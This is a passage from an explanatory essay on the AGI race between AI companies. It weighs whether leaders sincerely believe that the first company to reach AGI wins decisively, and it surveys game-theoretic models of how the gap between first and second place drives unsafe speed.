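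Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that the group who left OpenAI with him had believed more strongly than their colleagues that AI models would keep improving with more computing power. They had also believed more strongly that computing power alone wouldn't give a model good values, so safety needed separate work. On Lex Fridman's podcast in November 2024, he denied that they left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He thought it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to pursue your own with people you trust. In 2025 he said more bluntly that anyone working for a leader with insincere motives was just contributing to something bad.

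When they started OpenAI, Altman and Musk were mostly afraid of who would own AGI. Amodei's group, who founded Anthropic, were more worried about how carefully OpenAI would build it and whether they could believe its leaders. But both groups decided they couldn't fix the leading company and had to compete with it.

*Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay Anthropic published in March 2023, explained why the company had to compete. Some dangerous behavior may appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need access to those models to study it. Training them is expensive, so Anthropic sells a chatbot to help pay for it. Anthropic admitted that competing could speed up the technology it was worried about, but it thought that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. Anthropic also has to stay near the front for what Amodei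 calls a "race to the top", in which he hopes rivals will copy a careful company.

The argument about research was stronger in 2021 than people sometimes admit, because few outsiders could study a model like GPT-3 closely. But it only supports having access to frontier models, which a company can have without trying to lead. The argument about influence goes further, giving Anthropic a reason to pursue customers and capital as hard as anyone else.

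Some critics see the departure as another struggle over control. When asked about his memo to OpenAI's board in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever agreed that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever got some of his information from another executive, Mira Murati, so his account is partly hearsay. It also doesn't contradict Amodei's version, because someone who thinks a laboratory is careless might well want to take over its research.

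Other critics, less concerned with motives, point out that Amodei's group had led the work on GPT-3, which helped show the whole industry that bigger models work better. By leaving, the group gave OpenAI a competitor with nearly all the same knowledge. Axios argues that both companies' founding principles are now giving way to "an arms race for market share".

### Whether another competitor helps

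Musk and Sutskever also went on to start AI companies of their own. By OpenAI's timeline, Musk started xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Altman testified that Musk had also tried to hire away OpenAI's staff, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, seven months after helping to fire Altman.

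Even without greed or dishonesty, distrust of the leading AI company can create new companies almost without limit, because any company that takes the lead can be distrusted. People usually think they could do better, so a group that believes AGI is coming and that the leader can't handle it may start its own company. To have any effect, it needs the best researchers and a lot of computers, which means raising money from investors who expect something in return. If it succeeds, it becomes the leader that the next group doesn't trust.

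The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the clearest sign that newcomers speed up the race. Google had built chatbots but was reluctant to release them. ChatGPT alarmed Google's managers so much that they declared a "code red", and the company announced its chatbot Bard about two months later. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI had hurried ChatGPT out partly because its leaders had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Anthropic did have one, an early version of Claude, but had held it back, as its founders said a careful company should. Anthropic still seems to have made OpenAI go faster.

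No one can say how much slower AI development would have been with fewer companies. Chips were getting better anyway, and many of the same researchers would have worked at Google. But it is hard to see why Google would have rushed out a chatbot in early 2023 if OpenAI hadn't existed.

The case for having several competitors is that none of them can do whatever it likes. In 2015, Altman and Musk wanted to keep Google from having AGI to itself, and it doesn't. Musk's prediction that OpenAI would be irrelevant looks wrong, but he assumed OpenAI wouldn't raise billions of dollars, and it did. There is also some evidence for Amodei's race to the top. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones within nine months. But these policies are voluntary, and Anthropic loosened its own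 in 2026.

The case for starting a rival AI company depends on which danger someone fears. More competitors make it less likely that one person will use AGI to run the world, but they also make accidents more likely because each company has less time for safety work. Musk and Altman discussed both dangers in 2015, but starting another company mostly helps with the first.

Even that help depends on nobody getting a decisive lead. If the first company to reach AGI wins for good, five competitors will still produce one winner, which will have had less time to be careful, and Brockman's many equal agents would never exist. If the first company doesn't win for good, several companies can keep each other in check, but then Google's head start in 2015 was much less of a threat than the founders thought. So the belief that explained why they had to enter the race also implies that their entry wouldn't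 make the world safer. The best they could say is that a lead might not be decisive, and that if it was, they should be the ones to have it.

Competition can also make a company's refusal less effective. When Anthropic wouldn't let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon blacklisted it, and rivals accepted the terms Anthropic had rejected. The refusal would have been much harder to get around if Anthropic had been the only company with a frontier model. But the only company with one could instead have been a company that accepted the terms, in which case the Pentagon would have faced no refusal.

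## Telling conviction from salesmanship in claims about AGI

OpenAI's founders couldn't always tell what the others really wanted, even after working together for nearly two years. An outsider knows far less and may have only a podcast or blog post to go on.

The belief is that the first company to reach AGI wins a decisive prize, a reward so large and lasting that later arrivals get little. Someone might be certain that AGI is close, or that it could kill everyone, without believing this. Much of the evidence people offer for AI leaders' sincerity is about danger, so it doesn't settle what those leaders think about the prize.

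### What they say in private

People have less reason to perform in private, so it is a good sign of conviction if they say the same things there as in public. OpenAI's founders mostly pass this test in their early emails. Months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk about beating Google to AGI, and the founders described their fear of an "AGI dictatorship" in a letter they never expected to publish. They were less candid about openness, which the company advertised while Sutskever was already planning to reduce it.

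Claims about AGI made in private can also be sales pitches. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts a New Yorker report that Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In their emails from that year, the rival OpenAI's founders feared was Google. Altman may have worried about both, but he cited China when speaking to officials with a defense budget.

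The reporter Kevin Roose spent time at Anthropic in 2023, and Willison (2023) quotes his remark that "dread was a dominant theme" of his conversations there. Roose felt like a food writer at a restaurant where the staff only wanted to talk about food poisoning. Employees talking to a reporter aren't speaking entirely in private, but a marketing department probably wouldn't have chosen this message.

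### What they give up

Anthropic has suffered for refusing the Pentagon's terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons. President Trump said in February 2026 that he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could harm its reputation however the court cases end, and that customers might delay buying or not buy at all. This is good evidence that its leaders mean what they say about surveillance and weapons. It may also be slight evidence that they don't believe the first company to reach AGI wins, since a company that thought second place was worthless would be reluctant to lose the US government as a customer.

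Anthropic gave up nothing by supporting a pause, because its offer applied only if other leading laboratories stopped too. Its reason for that condition is better evidence of what it believes. An article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 龙's *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发*, excerpts Anthropic's argument that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever carried on while the others paused might inherit the lead. This concern suggests that Anthropic thinks a lead is valuable.

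Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has made money from the belief. His 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* argued that the free world's survival was at stake in the race with China. He then started a hedge fund that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, and Transformer calls the race narrative his "lucrative investment thesis". He would lose money if AI disappointed, so he is at least betting on something he said. But the fund invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers, which make money whoever wins, as long as the race continues.

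### Who is listening

Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. He was testifying about the misuse of Facebook users' data in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and had good reason to want fewer restrictions. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square, in what Transformer describes as a stunt to court the Chinese government. In its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules for training data.

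Samin claims in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that Anthropic's Jack Clark talks publicly about alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, but sounds much like OpenAI's lobbyists when he meets officials. Samin also thinks Anthropic uses its stated mission to attract idealistic recruits, as OpenAI once used its nonprofit structure. *What could be more topical on the EAF* describes a similar charge, that Anthropic lobbied against independent agencies and whistleblower protections while publicly appearing to support strong oversight.

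These accusations come from opponents, and leaving something out is less suspicious than adding something. A lobbyist who thinks AI might kill everyone could easily decide not to open with that. A threat that someone mentions only when they want money or a weaker law is harder to explain innocently.

Anthropic also presents a milder version of its fears to investors. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions this possibility only briefly in its prospectus and tries to sound like a normal company. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls the same warnings the wildest in the history of such filings. Both could be right, because Mills is comparing theWARNINGS with those of other companies, while Mowshowitz is comparing them with what Anthropic says elsewhere.

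Altman has recently been more consistent. When OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had filed to sell shares, he published a post arguing that AI should be widely distributed and not controlled by a handful of companies or governments, as reported in Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). He had written much the same in April. If he had only wanted to impress investors, he might have repeated his earlier claim about the light cone instead.

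### Where the money goes

A company's spending is evidence that it believes the first to reach AGI wins only if the spending would be foolish without that belief. Anthropic's commitments of about $895 billion may be reasonable without it, even though they far exceed its annualized revenue of about $80 billion. Revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considered a poor result, and at that rate it would more than quadruple in a year. He also found that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

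An executive who thought of AI as a huge but otherwise ordinary business could have signed the same contracts, since Anthropic had underestimated its need for computing power before. The contracts would still be a disaster if growth stopped because, as Mills points out, some require minimum payments whatever the demand, while customers can cut back fairly quickly.

Musk's spending is stranger. The part of SpaceX that contains xAI and the social network X had $818 million in revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). That is about a third less than Twitter's revenue in the quarter before he bought it. It is hard to see why anyone would build frontier models on that income without expecting something enormous.

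But Anthropic, a rival, has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. Three months of payments would be more than four times what SpaceX's own AI unit made in that quarter. If Musk still thinks that one company with superintelligence could take over the world, he is renting computers to a leading candidate to become that company. He may need the money to stay in the race, but the deal still looks more like the decision of someone who thinks of AI as a business.

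### What they sign

Leaders may be more careful in a prospectus than on a podcast, because shareholders can sue over misleading statements. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) traces the modern prospectus to the railway manias, after which investors needed someone to tell them what could go wrong. Before Anthropic filed, The State of AI argued that the company had been able to discuss existential risk with unusually few consequences, and that its officers and directors would now have to sign their names to what it said about that risk.

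*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk section for investors takes up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. But a company is more likely to get sued over a risk it left out than over one that never happened, so its lawyers tend to include everything. Anthropic even listed its own statements about AI's dangers as a risk, warning that they "may be used against us in litigation".

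Liability doesn't prevent salesmanship either. SpaceX told investors that its potential market in AI was worth $26.5 trillion (Bloomberg Government, *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market*, 2026). It would be hard to sue over this number, because SpaceX never promised to win any particular share of that market.

Anthropic's November amendment is better evidence. The company had said it might soon meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI. According to *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), Anthropic based the claim on internal measurements and on what it expected of its next models, and said no existing model had crossed the threshold. It also admitted that it had failed to notice earlier jumps in its research speed when they happened. A company making up a story to excite investors would probably have left that out. So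 Anthropic likely believes AI is speeding up its research, though its rivals may be speeding up just as much.

### The skeptics' case

Skeptics first ask who gains from the claim. If the first company to reach AGI wins, investors should pay almost any price for a stake in a company that might get there first, and ambitious researchers should want to work there. Anthropic's 2023 pitch deck is an obvious example of using the claim to attract investors. And if the alternative is that China wins, legislators should avoid regulating AI companies. According to Transformer, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

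Companies also tend to define winning in a way that suits their business. Nvidia, which sells chips, opposes export controls and says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Anthropic buys chips and wants to keep them from its Chinese competitors. Neither company has taken the position that would cost it money. Both might still be sincere, but at least one is wrong.

The claim also flatters the heads of software companies by casting them as people who will decide the fate of humanity. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* treats stories about the AGI race as a kind of prophecy about the end of the world. Grba (2026), an artist and researcher, argues that speculation about AGI and superintelligence fuels corporate rhetoric. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that such speculation draws attention and regulation away from people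 whom AI is already harming.

All this shows that the claim is useful to the people who make it, but they may still believe it. Skeptics also have trouble explaining why anyone would say that a single company will win, since telling the government that your company may soon be more powerful than the government is a poor way to avoid regulation. This may be why company leaders nearly always tell politicians that the winner will be a country.

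### Beliefs older than the money

The best evidence for sincerity is that people held these beliefs before anyone could get rich from them. Good and Bostrom were writing about superintelligence before OpenAI existed, and Altman wanted to beat Google when he was planning a nonprofit foundation. Musk and Altman were already wealthy and may have wanted the glory, but they weren't repeating a sales pitch that had worked for others.

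People have also given up good positions. Amodei's group left the company that had built GPT-3, and Coxon left Anthropic about two months before its shares began trading. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed, replied to Coxon that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". The State of AI reports that he also said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He wrote this a few weeks before Anthropic had to describe its risks to investors, so he wasn't trying to help the share price. But his statement, like most of the resignations, is about danger. Altman's 2015 email is better evidence of a belief that it matters who is first.

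### Why investors end up with believers

A simpler explanation than either honesty or fraud is that people easily believe things that justify what they already want to do. An analyst quoted in White's *Activity tagged "Anthropic"* suggests that Anthropic's safety justifications work because, to Anthropic, "they aren't justifications". The company's leaders think they are the only ones worried enough about superintelligence, and this belief excuses one decision after another. They could be fooling themselves even if they passed every test of sincerity.

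Investors then choose which believers to fund. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists overconfidence and the winner's curse among the distortions in an industry with so many venture-backed startups. In an auction for something of uncertain value, the highest bidder is often the person who overestimated it most. Suppose a hundred founders honestly estimate what AGI would be worth to whoever builds it first. Most conclude that it would be a good business and ask for a few million dollars, but one concludes that it is worth everything and asks for ten billion. If an investor like Son shares that view, the public will mostly hear from that founder.

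In this story, the leaders of the largest companies would all be sincere even if the average founder's estimate was right and theirs was far too high. So proof that they believe in the prize is only weak evidence that it exists.

The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, whom 龙 quotes, describes an AI laboratory as a mix of marketers, lawyers, researchers who want to build the next model, and "philosopher kings" who are sincerely worried about the future, rather than a single actor. These groups may all make the same statement for different reasons.

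### Talking a race into existence

Sincerity may matter less than it seems, because rivals have to respond to the claim either way. Suppose a rival's managers think there is a one in five chance that the first company to reach AGI will take everything. If being late could ruin them and hurrying would only waste some money, they will probably hurry. The person who made the claim then sees a rival speeding up and has a good reason to go faster, even if the claim began as an exaggeration.

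Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, were early to distinguish the dangers of talking about a race from those of having one. They warned that a race could encourage people to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely, and they looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. They thought some of the competition was real, since companies were competing for a small number of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals.

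Ó hÉigeartaigh has since become blunter. He calls the idea of a US–China race to a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", and an article in Transformer, which draws on a forthcoming paper he co-wrote, presents evidence for this. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project would need. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, but they invest a fraction of what American companies do.

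American race talk may be changing this. The AI Action Plan of 2025 opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. At a meeting in Shanghai that summer, a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that contributors to a Cambridge University essay series also warn that the arms-race framing gets its power less from being accurate than from becoming self-fulfilling.

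In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He hasn't applied the same suspicion to the belief that someone will build powerful AI anyway, though he and Altman have both used that belief to justify building AI themselves.

It is hard to tell how much of the race comes from talk about AGI. Google declared its code red because of ChatGPT, a product people were using, and it would probably have done so even if nobody at OpenAI had ever mentioned AGI. Companies also compete for customers in industries where nobody expects one winner to take everything.

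Whether leaders believe their own claims about AGI matters more when someone tries to stop the race. A leader who talks about the prize to raise money might drop the subject once investors preferred caution. A leader who believes in the prize would want proof that no rival was still training a model in secret.

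## How the gap between first and second place drives speed

A simple example shows how large the gap between first and second place has to be before companies race.

Suppose two companies are trying to build AGI. The winner gets a payoff of A and the runner-up gets B. If both work at the same speed, each has a 50% chance of winning. A company that speeds up while its rival doesn't raises its chance to 70%, which adds 0.2 × (A − B) to its expected payoff. But it also does less testing, and the added risk of accidents lowers its expected payoff by 10. It should therefore speed up if 0.2 × (A − B) is more than 10, which means the gap between A and B is more than 50.

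If A is 100 and B is 80, speeding up gains a company 4, less than the 10 it loses by doing so, and neither company speeds up. If A is 100 and B is 5, the gain is 19, and both do. A company gains just as much by speeding up when its rival already has, because this raises its chance of coming first from 30% back to 50%. But once both have sped up, their odds are even again and each has lost 10. Each can expect 42.5, instead of the 52.5 it could have expected if neither had sped up.

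We can tell very little from the size of A alone about whether companies will race. If the first prize is 1,000 and the second is 980, the gain from speeding up is still only 4, so nobody races. If the first prize is 60 and second place gets nothing, the gain is 12, and both companies race for a much smaller reward. Zuckerberg's case for heavy spending was mostly about how low B might be.

### When the whole prize grows

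The size of the prize can still matter, because in practice a bigger prize often comes with a bigger gap. If AGI is worth ten times as much to both companies, payoffs of 100 and 80 become 1,000 and 800, and the gain from speeding up rises from 4 to 40. If the harm from an accident stays the same, two companies that had been careful start to race.

But the accidents that people worry about most would also destroy the prize. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep improving a technology until each decides to stop for good. Every improvement risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. In one example, the firms divide a market, and each firm's share depends on how its technology compares with its rival's. Making the whole market ten times as valuable doesn't change when they stop, because they would gain ten times as much by continuing and lose ten times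 as much in a disaster.

The firms go further if a small lead wins a much larger share of the market. Fudenberg and Koh use γ for how strongly market share depends on the lead, and β for the rate at which a firm's own progress makes its technology more valuable. If each firm can see when the other stops, neither continues past the point where the rate of disaster reaches β + γ/2. When γ is zero, the firms split the market evenly whatever they do, and they stop where a monopolist would.

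In another of their examples, better technology lowers a firm's costs, and a bigger market makes both firms stop earlier. The firms already earn good margins, so a further cut in costs adds proportionally less to their profits. A very valuable AGI could therefore make companies more cautious if second place were also valuable.

### Enmity and the number of teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calls the gap "enmity". In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, finishes first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster.

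A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In the earlier example's terms, A is 1 and B is 1 − e, so enmity is the gap between them.

The result also depends on what the teams know. If they don't know anyone's capability, even their own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, a μ of 1 and full enmity, that is a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity brings both teams to full safety, and the danger disappears. The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

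| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each team knows its own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger. So does a higher μ, because cutting corners then makes less difference to who wins. Extra teams usually increase the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two.

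Surprisingly, the teams in the model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak will cut corners on safety to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close will do the same to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 at full enmity and 0.6 at half enmity.

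### When one side's accident hurts both

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. A country that keeps the normal pace while its rival accelerates wins with probability x, which is less than one half. Accelerating reduces a country's payoff by c, so it is the better choice, whatever the rival does, if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. When x is 0.3 and c is 10, this condition is the same as in the two-company example.

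But in this model both countries suffer from an accident even if only one accelerated, and this matters when the gap is small. Suppose again that A is 100 and B is 80. If both countries are careful, each expects 90, and a country that accelerates alone expects only 84, so neither wants to start. But once one has accelerated, the other is exposed to the harm from an accident anyway, and it expects 76 if it stays careful and 80 if it accelerates too. So there are two stable outcomes, one where both are careful and one where both race.

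Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each side will be careful if it is confident that the other will be. A large gap turns it into a prisoner's dilemma, where each side accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Confidence that the other side will be careful then only makes accelerating more attractive.

Hassabis talks as if he were in a coordination game. Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* that an interviewer at Davos asked him whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so". Someone who thought first place was worth everything would be tempted to agree to the pause and then keep going. That person might also give the same answer, so it doesn't prove that Hassabis sees the race differently.

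Companies choose their pace many times, so Abraham and colleagues also study a repeated game in which AGI might arrive in any round and end it. The two sides can agree to be careful and threaten to race from then on if either cheats. Suppose the gap is again large, with payoffs of 100 and 5, and both paces earn the same until AGI arrives. Cheating adds 19 to a company's payoff if AGI arrives before the other side can respond, but it also brings the accident penalty of 10 whenever AGI arrives. Their formula implies that the threat deters cheating as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below about 53%.

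Even a very large gap between first and second place need not cause a race if AGI is far enough away. As AGI gets closer, an agreement to develop it carefully becomes harder to keep, because there may be no later chance to punish a side that cheats. The agreement is easier to keep if careful development earns more in the meantime, but each side also has to be able to tell when the other has cheated.

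RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* also begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, but it reaches a much less hopeful conclusion about repeated play. In the model, the two countries sabotage each other, although cooperation would produce the highest growth. Repeating the game makes the competition worse, as do powerful new weapons and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Companies don't usually have these military options, so the first RAND model is probably a better guide to how they would behave.

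### Racing toward an expected loss

Companies might race even if they expected AGI to be bad for them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, the firms put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical market size, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

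"Market size" here seems to mean the number of firms rather than customer spending. In an article about the work, UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists teach, writes that extra resources may improve safety in markets with "fewer players". Below the critical size, firms with more resources spend enough of them on safety to reduce the danger, but above it, more resources make a catastrophe more likely. Limiting companies' access to computing power could therefore backfire if only a few companies were competing.

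Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of causing a disaster that costs every company 200. Otherwise, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing. The expected payoff is −20 for the winner and −80 for the loser. Both would prefer that nobody built AGI, but winning is still worth 60 more than losing. With the odds and accident costs from the two-company example, that difference is enough to make both companies speed up.

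This reasoning depends on someone else building AGI anyway. If a company could prevent the disaster by withdrawing, it would withdraw, because 0 is better than −20. Altman's 2015 argument for starting OpenAI had the same structure, although he thought AGI could turn out very well.

Tan finds something similar and calls it the "suicide region", where companies invest and deploy as fast as they can despite an expected loss. Tan argues that this overturns the logic of nuclear deterrence, in which the threat of a big enough shared catastrophe makes everyone hold back. But *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that a high enough risk does make companies hold back. Its model has two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both are exposed to disaster.

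In Fudenberg and Koh's model, which compares racing with restraint, only racing is stable when the risk is low. At intermediate levels, both racing and mutual restraint are stable, and at high levels only restraint is. A firm that pauses can expect its rival to notice and pause too, since the rival also wants to survive. The firms in Bueno de Mesquita's model can't respond to each other this way because they make their decisions once. Falling behind is much worse for the firms in Tan's model, where second place pays almost nothing, than for those in Fudenberg and Koh's, where a firm that falls behind still makes some profit.

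Real companies often respond to each other only after a delay, because they keep their newest models to themselves. Fudenberg and Koh show that a longer delay makes restraint harder to sustain, since a firm can build a lead before its rival finds out. In *Racing to Ruin*, both firms may continue until disaster is certain if news that one had stopped would take too long to reach the other. The same happens if each firm has too little trust that the other is rational enough to stop.

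This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information was dangerous. Their teams learn how strong their rivals are before making a single choice, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival has slowed down and can then slow down too. It could be harmful for companies to know exactly how close the race is and still very useful for them to know that a rival has paused.

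### How much speed the prize might explain

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster companies would go because of a prize for winning. In the model, three laboratories each keep something of value if they survive, and the winner also gets a prize worth three times that, so it ends up with four times as much as each of the others. The race runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that is better than top human experts in every field.

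Gan varies how much arriving early improves a laboratory's odds of winning the prize. In the baseline, a one-year head start multiplies its odds against each rival by 2.5. The last row of the table shows the result if all three laboratories follow a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff.

| Effect of arriving early | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
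|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the baseline | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Baseline | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Half the baseline | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| None | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the effect of arriving early so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research. These numbers are therefore not forecasts. The model can't prove that the prize is what makes companies hurry today, but it suggests that making the contest a little less decisive could slow them down a lot.

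The gap also does more damage because the laboratories share the danger. Each of the three counts only a third of the danger it adds. If each counted all of it but still competed for the prize, they would spend 3.1% of their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 33%. Gan gets 50% only when the laboratories compete for the prize and each counts just its own share of the danger.

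A rule that improves safety without changing the gap may therefore reduce risk less than expected. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan expects that the accord won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much by going faster. If every laboratory in the model had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. It would fall further if the laboratories didn't respond to the requirement by racing faster.

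One company's restraint may not do much either. According to UChicago Harris, rivals should slow down when a company credibly commits to going slower, but in Gan's baseline, a slight slowdown by one laboratory barely affects the others, and a large one slows them somewhat. A company could also commit to sharing its winnings. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) analyzes this option using the same idea of enmity.

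### Mistakes and later finish lines

People may not respond to a prize as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development was faster and had a higher immediate payoff, but it increased a participant's own risk, up to 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers found that early habits, the opponent's behavior and fear of falling behind could all lead people to choose unsafe development, so a taste for risk didn't fully explain their choices.

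The experiment's results fit the idea that people race because they don't want to come second. But the experiment varied only the maximum risk, so it can't show whether people take more risks when the reward for second place is smaller. Someone could test this by varying that reward in the same game.

The simpler models also leave out mistakes about who is ahead. Teams in Armstrong's model may lack information about capabilities, but they never hold false beliefs about them. With full enmity and public capabilities, a leader with a lead of 0.5 would choose a safety level of 0.5. If it wrongly believed that its lead was only 0.1, it would choose 0.1 and take a large risk to hold off a rival that was no threat. Mistakes can also lead people to quit a race, as when Musk gave up on OpenAI.

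Companies may also disagree about how much first and second place are worth. Abraham and colleagues assume that both sides see the same benefits and risks, and they list this as a limitation. Suppose one company thinks second place is worth 80 and its rival thinks it is worth 5. If each company is harmed only by its own accidents, the company that values second place at 80 stays careful while its rival speeds up. But if any accident harms both, the first company has nothing left to protect by being careful, so it speeds up too. In that case, a single company that believes the first to reach AGI wins everything can start a race even if its rivals think it is mistaken.

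Most of these models also have only one finish line, but *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2018) considers an intermediate prize on the way to AGI. In its model, every team pays for its research whether or not it wins, so only the most competitive teams take part when the winner takes everything. The intermediate prize raises the quality of the research.

Real companies pass many such points, and the gap at each one depends on what a lead is worth later. Suppose the first company to automate its research makes only 20 more than the second. If the second can quickly catch up, speeding up is worth 4, and neither has a reason to race. But suppose the winner then has an 80% chance of winning the next contest, where the gap is 200, and the loser has only a 20% chance. This adds 120 to the gap in the first contest, bringing it to 140, and speeding up is now worth 28. Two companies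 could therefore expect the same modest immediate prize but disagree about whether to race for it, because only one expects the lead to last.

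## How a lead in AI could become permanent

A lead in AI will last if being ahead helps the leader more than imitation helps its rivals. In most industries, the leader learns from more customers and has more money to invest, while its rivals hire its staff, read its papers and copy its products. A two-year lead can disappear and a three-month lead can keep growing, depending on how strong imitation is.

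A company could use a lead in AI to extend that lead in four main ways. Its AI could speed up the research that produces better AI. Wide use of its products could supply data for better models, and income from customers could pay for more computing power. The company could also use its position to hold rivals back.

### AI that speeds up AI research

I. J. Good's machine that designs a better machine is the oldest of these ideas. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson worked out a more exact version, asking what would happen if AI could do all the work of an AI company's researchers. Their answer, summarized in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, is that the feedback from AI improving AI could overcome diminishing returns and greatly accelerate progress. They call this a software intelligence explosion because better algorithms and data would drive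 it, even if the company bought no more chips.

If a company makes its software twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the easy discoveries come first, so each doubling takes more research than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one needs 1.6 times as much research as the one before. Because the workforce also doubles each time, the second takes 4.8 months and the third 3.8. If each doubling instead needed three times as much research, the first three would take six, nine and 13.5 months, and progress would slow down even though AI was doing all the research.

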